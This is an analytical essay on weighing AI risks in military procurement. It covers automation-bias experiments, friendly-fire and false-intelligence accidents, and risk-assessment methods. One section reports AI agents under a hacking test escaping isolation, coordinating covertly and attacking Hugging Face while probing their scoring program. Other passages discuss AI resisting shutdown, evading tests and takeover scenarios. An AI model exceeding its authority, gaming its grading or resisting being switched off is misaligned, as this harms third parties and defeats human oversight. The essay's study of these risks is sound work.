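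Describing the AI as thoroughly tested, rather than still in training, raised the rate at which people changed their answers by less than two percentage points. People were also more willing to follow a half-trained AI than a half-trained human analyst. If a ministry fields an unfinished system with a warning label, the label probably won't make its operators much more careful.

These figures measure reliance, and some of that reliance was sensible. Horowitz and Kahn counted any changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the participants needed help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising, barely better than guessing. An experienced air-defence crew would do much better unaided. Few participants scored near the top of the scale for AI background, so the estimate for people with the most AI background is less certain than the others.

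Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The paper starts from two opposing predictions. Officers might rely on AI too much because they work fast and few have technical training, or their training in weapons and responsible decision-making might make them more careful. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the AI's advice was better calibrated.

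This is encouraging, because an officer's judgement is the safeguard that armed forces most often rely on when they buy decision-support software. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that the academy's training caused the difference. Timing may also matter, because the public had taken the test by June 2023 and the cadets took it in May 2025, after two years in which many people had started using chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers, 45% of those invited, and none had yet served as an officer.

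The larger gap is between the test and real targeting. The participants judged ten planes on a screen, and nobody died if they were wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven software, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received in minutes targeting information that used to take hours or days. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has to approve far more recommendations, and no one has shown that the cadets would judge as well at that pace.

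Better software may not solve automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen Maven mark a thousand vehicles correctly has little reason to look hard at the next one. Before fielding such a system, a ministry could test for this by inserting wrong recommendations into a long, tiring exercise and counting how many the officers approve. It should also count the correct recommendations they reject, because ignoring a correct warning can also get people killed.

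## Accidents and near misses with systems in use

In real operations, unlike exercises, nobody plants the errors, and people may discover them only after a missile has left its launcher.

These failures are of three kinds, and a single accident can involve more than one. A sensor or program may simply give a wrong answer. People may also trust a wrong answer and act on it without checking it well enough. In the third kind, a system pursues its task beyond what anyone authorised it to do, and only this failure resembles the loss of control in the scientists' warnings.

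### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring a new satellite system for detecting American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. Soviet ground radar detected no missiles in the minutes that followed. Investigators later concluded that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flare of rockets.

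Petrov explained his reasoning to the Washington Post in 1999. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system had gone into service in a hurry. He also had what he called a funny feeling in his gut, and he put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

This was an ordinary error by the machine, and Petrov did not trust it too much. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Rodriguez, introducing an interview recorded in October 2025, probably overstates the danger in writing that reporting the attack would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory strike. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither superpower would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. Still, a false report of an attack could have been dangerous, because relations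 were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The Soviet Union never published an investigation, and much of the story depends on Petrov's own memory.

Rodriguez was interviewing Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre asked what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. He pointed out that nobody knows what data to train such a system on, because nobody knows what a surprise nuclear attack would look like. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no comparable way to check whether a warning of nuclear attack is accurate.

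Part of Petrov's judgement would have been easy to automate. A rule that required confirmation from radar would also have rejected this alarm, so the case supports having a second, independent sensor as much as it supports having a human judge. His other reason, that five missiles made no sense as an opening attack, would have been harder to write into software, because the engineers would have had to think of it beforehand.

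Scharre also describes a Soviet system from the same decade, VRYAN, which failed because of the people who supplied its data. It was meant to estimate how likely a surprise American attack was from signs such as blood banks stockpiling blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents sent in bogus reports, and with that data even a perfect program would have given bad warnings.

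### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on them automatically or with its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

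A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, identified several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many such weapons from around the world. They were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much tighter ones.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably failed.
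- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported his aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile.

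In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles, but found that crews' largely automatic way of operating it suited a heavy missile attack and not the war they were in. Patriot units faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. At that ratio, even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone on the coalition's own side. IFF had also performed badly in training exercises before the war, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

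The shootdowns involved both ordinary error and misplaced trust. The Patriot stayed within its task, applying rules written by engineers to objects that officers had set it to detect. The warnings about superintelligence would not have helped a buyer foresee this, but a test with many friendly aircraft, some with broken IFF, might have.

The problem has persisted beyond the software used in 2003. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning from strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and shot one down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew had placed too much trust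 in the equipment meant to prevent such mistakes, and one cause of the incident was a "false belief" that the data link and IFF were working.

### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated among US forces. It wrongly identified part of the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in flight when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

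The story comes from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

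The chatbot's mistake was a hallucination, a false statement that sounds credible, which language models often produce. The analyst trusted it too readily and so, more understandably, did the people who began planning a boarding. Officers are used to assuming that whoever wrote a document in that format has checked the evidence, and the second use of AI put an unchecked answer into that format. Officials learned that AI had been involved only when they reviewed the report.

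The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) includes a summary in which the analyst, rather than the chatbot, misidentified the cargo. Either description is fair, because the chatbot supplied the wrong answer and the analyst put it into an official report.

The press coverage goes back to CNN and its four anonymous sources, so the many headlines are not separate evidence. The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* attributes the account to the Department of Defense, but Ynetnews reports that the department did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senators have since asked for investigations, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial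 or government product.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the public evidence is not enough to judge whether a boarding would have led to fighting. The chatbot gave no orders, and people stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship. But they stopped it very late, and no rule seems to have required anyone to check the report. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it.

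Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research organisation, told the Daily Caller News Foundation (in an article carried by The Western Journal) that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and that the analyst probably should not have used it this way. Such uses make it hard to sort purchases by intended use. A ministry might test a targeting system for years but buy a chatbot as office software, and an analyst might then use the chatbot to help decide which ship to board.

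A deadlier case in the same war involved targeting software. On 28 February an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 157 people, including about 123 children, according to United Nations investigators. Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the software, the Maven Smart System, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Western Journal. CNN's sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated its information to show the school, Air Force Times reports.

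Old data can mislead officers even when no AI is involved. Lynch compared Minab with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from bad map information. If the report about the Pentagon's findings is right, Minab was an ordinary error that misplaced trust in Maven made worse. It is unclear how much worse, because a human planner with the same file might have chosen the same target.

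CNN presented the ship incident as a more immediate danger than AI getting out of control, because people had nearly made a grave decision based on false information. That is a reasonable reading of the ship incident and of Minab, but a different kind of failure had occurred at OpenAI before CNN published its story.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

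OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, released reviews the same day. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

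In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre defined autonomy as the freedom a machine has to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time. OpenAI had given its agents a good deal of freedom in how they worked and had tried to limit where they worked. The agents went beyond that limit while still working on the test. Of these cases, the intrusion is therefore the clearest example of a system pursuing its task beyond what it was authorised to do.

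People also made mistakes. The isolation failed, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only a week after the attack had ended. A sceptic could therefore call this a badly built test, in which agents instructed to hack found a way out and kept hacking. That explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but METR's finding about the scoring program is needed to explain why hundreds of them joined an attack that wasn't part of their assignment.

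The finding also shows that an interest in how their work would be graded was enough to make the agents dangerous, without any desire for power or resentment of their makers. Dafoe and Russell described this mechanism in 2016, when they argued that the danger lies in the objective people give a machine. The intrusion is good evidence that agents can go beyond their authority. But because these agents were not superintelligent and OpenAI could still act to contain them, it is much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control.

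About 500 of the agents did not take part. A buyer who had watched only a few of them might have seen nothing wrong.

### What the intrusion means for armed forces

OpenAI is also one of the suppliers of GenAI.mil, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists other companies that provide AI to the Department of Defense, including SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools used by military and intelligence analysts are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, armed forces should expect these tools to have the same faults as the commercial models.

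However, systems from the same supplier can carry different risks. The model that OpenAI tests for hacking may differ from the one a clerk uses on GenAI.mil, and the clerk's agent may only have permission to read a folder and write a summary. The agents in July were working on hacking tasks, which made an intrusion far more likely than ordinary office work would. The ship incident is a better guide to what will go wrong in most uses of GenAI.mil.

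The comparison is closest for military cyber units, which would want an agent for the skills OpenAI was testing. Scharre expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, because it takes place in software and already moves at machine speed. He notes that people designed each new variant of Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet. An agent that could change its own methods would be harder to stop.

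In a military operation, such an agent could be safer than the ones in July because it might have no scoring program to investigate and officers might watch it more closely. But commanders also measure success, for example by counting the enemy computers an agent has disabled, and the agent could raise that number in ways they did not intend. Its authority would also be harder to define. A civilian tester can forbid attacks on anything outside the test, but a military agent has permission to attack some real networks and not others, and those networks may share equipment.

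A mistake by a military system would also have worse consequences. Hugging Face responded to the intrusion by disclosing it. A government that found a foreign military's AI agents in its power grid might reasonably treat this as an act of war, and might not wait a week for the other side to work out what its software had done.

Two other people who spoke to the Daily Caller News Foundation suggested buying models that do one task and have no connection to the internet. They were Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Tyler Saltsman, who runs a company that sells such models to the US military. A model with fewer abilities and fewer connections has fewer ways to exceed its authority. But isolation works only if people set it up correctly, and OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. Isolation would not have prevented the mistake about the Chinese ship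 either, because a chatbot can misread a cargo manifest without any connection.

### What the cases leave out

Outsiders know far more about the intrusion into Hugging Face than about the Chinese ship. OpenAI and two other organisations published reviews within about six weeks of the attack. The ship incident became public only months later, when people spoke anonymously to CNN, and the ship's name is still secret. Military systems may have exceeded their authority without the public hearing of it, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred.

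Dramatic cases are also more likely to become known. Journalists cover a false report that sends aircraft towards a Chinese ship, but not one that an analyst deletes. One of CNN's sources said the ship was not an isolated case but gave no number. Errors that nobody noticed are missing too, and they may matter most for judging misplaced trust, because the people involved never found out they were wrong.

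The largest gap in the evidence is how often these systems have been used without an accident. Scharre says that armed forces have had automated air defences for decades but have rarely used them in their automatic modes in conflict, so the small number of known accidents is little evidence of how safe they are. For Maven, the missing figure is the number of mistakes. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that on the first day of the war with Iran, Maven produced coordinates for hundreds of strikes and helped US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. One of the strikes that day destroyed a school. Without knowing how many of the others were mistakes, nobody can tell whether the error rate was low or high.

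Even if an AI system's error rate were known, it would need to be compared with the human error rate. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian deaths by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of the casualties it examined to mistaken identification. Collections of AI accidents omit those casualties because people made the mistakes. A ministry that decided against a targeting aid because of Minab would still need to know how often its officers choose the wrong building without one.

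## Methods for weighing a speculative risk against a present one

Armed forces can estimate how often they shoot down friendly aircraft because they keep records of these mistakes, but no such record exists for superintelligence. A buyer who worries about both dangers needs a way to compare them, and the method US military engineers already use works much better for friendly fire than for superintelligence.

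### The safety matrix

The method comes from the standard MIL-STD-882. Its current edition, 882E, dates from 2012, and a standards catalogue lists a 2023 amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety*, as the latest text. The Air Force still applied this version in a May 2026 supplement, although a successor is in preparation. According to a 2024 briefing from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in 882E. The definitions below come from the 2012 edition.

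The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. Engineers estimate how severe and how likely the mishap would be, then look up the risk level in a matrix.

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
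|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (will occur several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely to occur sometime) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (so unlikely that it may never occur) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, cause significant, irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical mishaps include those that could put three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The two lower categories cover lesser injuries and losses.

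An air-defence battery could mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile and fire on it. This hazard is Catastrophic because it could kill the aircraft's crew. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 offer some data on its probability. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate was about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties. An earlier NDIA briefing puts the Remote band between one in a thousand and one in a million. That range includes one in 20,000, so the risk appears to be Serious.

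But that band applies to the life of an item, in this case a battery, which may track thousands of friendly aircraft. The standard also describes each level for a whole fleet, and there an Occasional mishap is one that "will occur several times". Two shootdowns in ten days fit this description well and raise the risk to High. The same accidents can therefore produce two ratings, depending on what the engineers count. Many of the 41,000 sorties also never came near a Patriot, so the rate for aircraft within its range must have been higher.

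The rating matters because an official with the right authority has to accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree. Engineers first have to look for ways to reduce the risk, beginning with the most effective:

1. Choose a design that removes the hazard.
2. Change the design so that a mishap is less likely or less severe.
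3. Add a feature that interrupts the mishap.
4. Add a device that warns people of the danger.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

A design change to the Patriot might narrow its criteria for an anti-radiation missile so that a Tornado coming in to land no longer meets them. A warning device could alert the crew when the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft isn't working. The Department of Defense advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment supports this advice for AI, since people relied on a half-trained system almost as much as on a tested one.

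The standard also assesses software separately, taking into account how much autonomy and authority each function has. This assessment helps determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. A buyer can make it without knowing how often the software will fail, so it is more useful for a new AI agent than the main matrix.

### What happens to a catastrophe in the matrix

The standard's top severity category begins at one death, so it includes the death of a single pilot, the destruction of a city and the extinction of humanity. Engineers have no records from which to estimate the probability of extinction. The standard allows them to use its verbal descriptions of probability when they lack figures, but for superintelligence they would have no evidence for choosing between "unlikely" and "so unlikely".

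This can produce strange rankings. Suppose one hazard has a one in 10,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a one in two million chance of killing a billion people. The first hazard's probability is rated Remote, which makes its risk Serious, while the second's is rated Improbable, which makes its risk only Medium. Yet the second hazard would kill 500 people on average, and the first 0.0001.

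A low rating can also let a fairly junior official make the decision. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre in Tennessee, the Air Force treats both Medium and Low risks as Low, and a squadron commander or director can approve them. That rule would cover a catastrophe rated Improbable, although nobody wrote it with superintelligence in mind.

The boundary at one in a million has no deep justification. According to the NDIA briefing, a committee chose the figure, which came from the munitions world and "seemed unapproachable". The committee didn't have enough levels to space them all by a factor of ten, so it went from one in a thousand directly to one in a million.

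A Department of Defense programme could fix part of this by adding a category for mass deaths, because the standard permits other definitions if officials formally approve them and derive them from the original tables. The programme would still have no way to estimate the probability of such deaths. Engineers use the matrix to rate the hazards of one system, so it also has no obvious place for a purchase's effect on an arms race or a rival's reaction to it.

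### Expected value

Another approach is to multiply each outcome's probability by the number of deaths it would cause, and compare the results. Aguirre used this method in his Future of Life Institute post on autonomous weapons to argue that replacing soldiers with machines would be a bad exchange.

He imagined a war in which N soldiers would be expected to die. There is a probability Pn that this war or a related one turns nuclear, which would kill M people. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, those N deaths disappear, but the probability of nuclear war changes to Py. The expected deaths are then:

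- with human soldiers, N + Pn·M
- with autonomous weapons, Py·M

Subtracting the first from the second gives (Py − Pn)·M − N. If the result is positive, the autonomous weapons cause more deaths than they prevent.

Aguirre put N at tens of thousands at most and M at between 1 and 7 billion. If N is 10,000 and M is 1 billion, the result is zero when Py − Pn is 10,000 divided by 1 billion, or one in 100,000. An increase that small in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out all the soldiers' lives the weapons save. If M is 7 billion, an increase of one in 700,000 is enough.

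| Change in the chance of nuclear war | Expected extra deaths with autonomous weapons |
|---|---|
| Up 1 percentage point | 9,990,000 |
| Up 0.001 percentage points | 0 |
| No change | −10,000 |
| Down 0.001 percentage points | −20,000 |
| Down 1 percentage point | −10,010,000 |

Aguirre's post instead gives the formula as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from his own terms. If the weapons leave the chance of nuclear war unchanged, his formula gives zero, when it should show 10,000 lives saved. The mistake hardly matters for a large increase in risk. At one percentage point, for example, his formula gives 9,999,900 extra deaths rather than 9,990,000. But it obscures the point at which the two effects cancel out, which is the most useful result of the calculation.

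The lower half of the table shows how much depends on the sign of Py − Pn. Aguirre thought it was positive, mainly because fast, unpredictable machines could escalate a conflict before people could intervene. Someone else could argue that a commander whose patrol boats have no crews can risk letting an unidentified aircraft come close, and so is less likely to start a war by shooting first. If that effect is slightly larger than the escalation risk, the same arithmetic favors autonomous weapons. We can't settle the question from history, because detecting a change of one in 100,000 would require observing an unrealistically large number of wars.

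Aguirre also applied the method to nuclear war in general, citing estimates of about 0.5% to 20% for the chance of one between global powers over the next few decades. Raising that chance by a tenth would add between 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. The higher figure is 300 times the lower, and both rest on the assumption that the weapons increase the risk.

The difficulty is worse with superintelligence, because M could be everyone alive. A critic could use the formula to stop almost any purchase by claiming that it adds slightly to the danger, and a vendor could just as easily use it to defend the purchase by claiming that the product slightly reduces the danger. The calculation is still worth doing, because the threshold makes the disagreement more precise. Two officials can argue about whether a particular drone could plausibly raise the chance of nuclear war by one in 100,000,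 using what they know about where it will fly and who might mistake it for an attack. But they should be very reluctant to treat the calculated result as a measurement.

### Choices that do well in several futures

The Dispatch commentary *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. One way to choose precautions without estimating probabilities is to look for measures that do reasonably well in many possible futures, even if they are not the best in any of them.

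Suppose a ministry is considering buying an AI agent to defend its networks. It could let the agent act freely, require human approval for major commands, or not buy it. If such agents are reliable, an unsupervised agent might be worth 10 points to the ministry, a supervised one 7 and no agent 0. If they exceed their authority, the scores might be −50, −5 and 0.

The ministry can then compare its choices by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best choice in each future. The free agent's worst regret is 50 points, and the supervised agent's is 5. Not buying has a worst regret of 10, because the ministry would have missed a useful product. The supervised agent is therefore the safest choice by this measure.

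These scores are invented, and a real ministry's would also be partly guesswork. If officers approved commands so carelessly that the supervised agent's bad score was −15, not buying would have the smallest regret. The ministry can estimate that score in an exercise, but it can't estimate the probability of superintelligence that way. It also has to decide which futures to compare, because including one wildly implausible disaster could determine the result.

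### The Canadian scenario exercise

Governments can use scenario exercises to find futures worth comparing. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, organised it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research organisation. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the group considered, all set around 2030 and built from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers lead the field.

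| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | About as capable as now, easier to control | More misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing their part in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast war | Cooperate internationally to prevent conflict |
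| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody can control | The end of humanity or of its power over its future | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The comparison shows that a good policy for one future can be a poor one for another. Promoting adoption makes sense if AI progress stalls, because a country that adopts AI slowly may fall behind economically and militarily. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that excessive adoption could push people out of decision-making. They suggest identifying areas, such as nuclear launch and critical infrastructure, where governments may need to limit AI use.

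They also recommend making AI more reliable and controllable through research, standards and incentives, which would help in most of the scenarios. It would reduce ordinary failures if AI stalled and make a rogue system less likely if AI kept advancing. But it isn't a good answer to the hyperpower future, where the superintelligence's obedience to its owner makes tyranny possible. For that danger, the workshop proposed checks and balances so that no single executive, leader or country controls the system.

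The organisers chose the scenarios to illustrate neglected risks and did not claim that they were equally likely. They thought a stall improbable, for example, but included it to mark one end of the range. A ministry would be wrong to give all five equal weight. The participants also discussed national policy in broad terms, so a procurement team would have to write scenarios about its own product, network and officers.

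### Putting numbers on scenarios

Insurers have long had to price disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, give an example from the US terrorism-insurance programme. The government described a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner in Atlanta, the time of the explosion and the wind direction. Insurers then had to estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the claims from injured workers.

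Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular process for estimating the risks of AI catastrophes. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then start again with new scenarios.

In the simplest model underwriters use, the expected loss over a period is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss from each. If underwriters expected an agent to break into a power company's network once in 50 years, at a cost of $2 billion, the expected loss would be $40 million a year. A ministry could compare that figure with the cost of extra safeguards.

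The method deals with a problem that Aguirre's calculation leaves out. He knew which disaster he was worried about, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with AI. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, some possible harms may not have occurred to anyone, so an analyst can't assign them a probability. Writing more scenarios uncovers some of these harms.

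Adding detail to a scenario can also reduce exaggerated fears. A vague story about AI taking over an army may sound likely until someone has to explain which network it enters, whose password it uses and why no officer notices. The underwriters can then take into account that each step could fail. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the people who write the scenarios. In a ministry, they should probably also be independent of the office that wants to buy the system.

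The evidence for the proposal is so far a mathematical model in which repeated speculation gives better estimates than past events alone. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. An insurer pricing the risk of the Atlanta bomb knows how TNT and caesium behave, but has no comparable knowledge of a superintelligence. The method therefore seems more promising for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face than for the scientists' most extreme warning.

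### RAND's five problems

A ministry can also check a plan against a fixed list of dangers. Jim Mitre of RAND offered the US Senate such a list in March 2025, as a way to judge whether the next National Defense Strategy took AGI seriously. Mitre defined AGI as having human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which makes his term broad enough to include superintelligence. His five problems are these:

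- **Wonder weapons.** One country might suddenly gain a decisive advantage, for example in cyberwarfare, which could upset the military balance and speed up the race.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or forces that hide over forces that search. The countries that adopt AGI best could benefit more than the one that invents it.
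- **Empowered non-experts.** AGI might guide people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, although following those steps would still be difficult.
- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act independently in the world and resist attempts to switch it off.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself cause a war, even if the technology never works, because a government may act on what it believes its rival is about to achieve.

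Mitre told an interviewer for RAND that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize for any one" problem. A crash programme like the Manhattan Project might put the United States ahead but provoke China into racing harder. A moratorium would address the risk of an AI escaping control, but another country might use the time to overtake the United States and turn the technology into a weapon.

He also wanted cyber operators to experiment with the most advanced models so that the government would not be taken by surprise. These experiments would help operators prepare for a wonder weapon, but an agent with access to real networks could create the fourth problem on the list, and a rival that discovered the agent there might suspect an attack. Running the experiments on an isolated network would keep most of the benefit and reduce both dangers.

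A list like this doesn't show how much of one danger is worth accepting to reduce another. It also leaves out ordinary errors. A targeting aid could pass a check against all five problems and still mark a school as a military building, so a ministry would need the safety matrix as well.

### Measures that help against both kinds of risk

Because no method gives a reliable probability for superintelligence, it makes sense to begin with measures that are worth taking even if the scientists are wrong. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national AI strategy.

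Testing is the clearest example of a measure that helps with both risks. A trial that exposed the Patriot missile system's trouble with friendly aircraft would have been worth running even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. A test in which an AI agent finds a password it isn't supposed to use could reveal both a security fault and the agent's tendency to exceed its authority. The Department of Defense already requires a senior review of certain autonomous weapons, and tests like these would give reviewers evidence. But the results apply only to the model tested, and a far more capable one might behave well because it recognises the test.

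The ability to switch a system off is similar. A crew needs it when a gun starts tracking the wrong aircraft, and a network team needs it when an agent behaves oddly. The switch has to work under realistic conditions, so testers should try it while the system is busy and its communications are poor. For a cyber agent, they also need to check that no copies keep running elsewhere. The switch protects people from current systems and somewhat better ones, but a superintelligence might prevent anyone from using it.

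Limiting what a system can access also helps with both present and speculative risks. An agent that summarises reports doesn't need permission to send commands to a weapons network. Removing the permission protects the network from hackers today and from a more capable agent after the next update.

These measures have drawbacks, and some reduce one danger while making another worse. Requiring a sailor to approve each shot from a Phalanx gun would do nothing about superintelligence and might let a missile hit the ship. A radio-operated off switch gives the enemy something to attack. When a measure, such as a long delay in buying a reliable targeting aid, is useful only if superintelligence arrives, the ministry has to judge how plausible the warnings are.

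### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Military scientists have considered speculative catastrophes before. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, feared that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion.

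Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. In an interview 40 years later, quoted by Nautilus, he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", but he still helped to check it. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, further calculations by Bethe and Teller appeared to confirm the physicist Emil Konopinski's results and removed the remaining doubts before the first bomb test in July 1945.

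Teller and Konopinski wrote up the argument with Cloyd Marvin in a report dated 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot region loses it, so the physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. They didn't know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a rate that exaggerated the danger. Even then, the hot region always lost energy, mainly through radiation, faster than the reactions produced it.

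At extreme temperatures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But according to the report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. In a large enough volume of hot air, the scattering of light by electrons would also carry energy away from the reaction. Even so, the three physicists wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

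Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the oceans "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination. He had never believed the danger was real, but he took the question seriously because checking took little effort and a mistake could have ended life on Earth.

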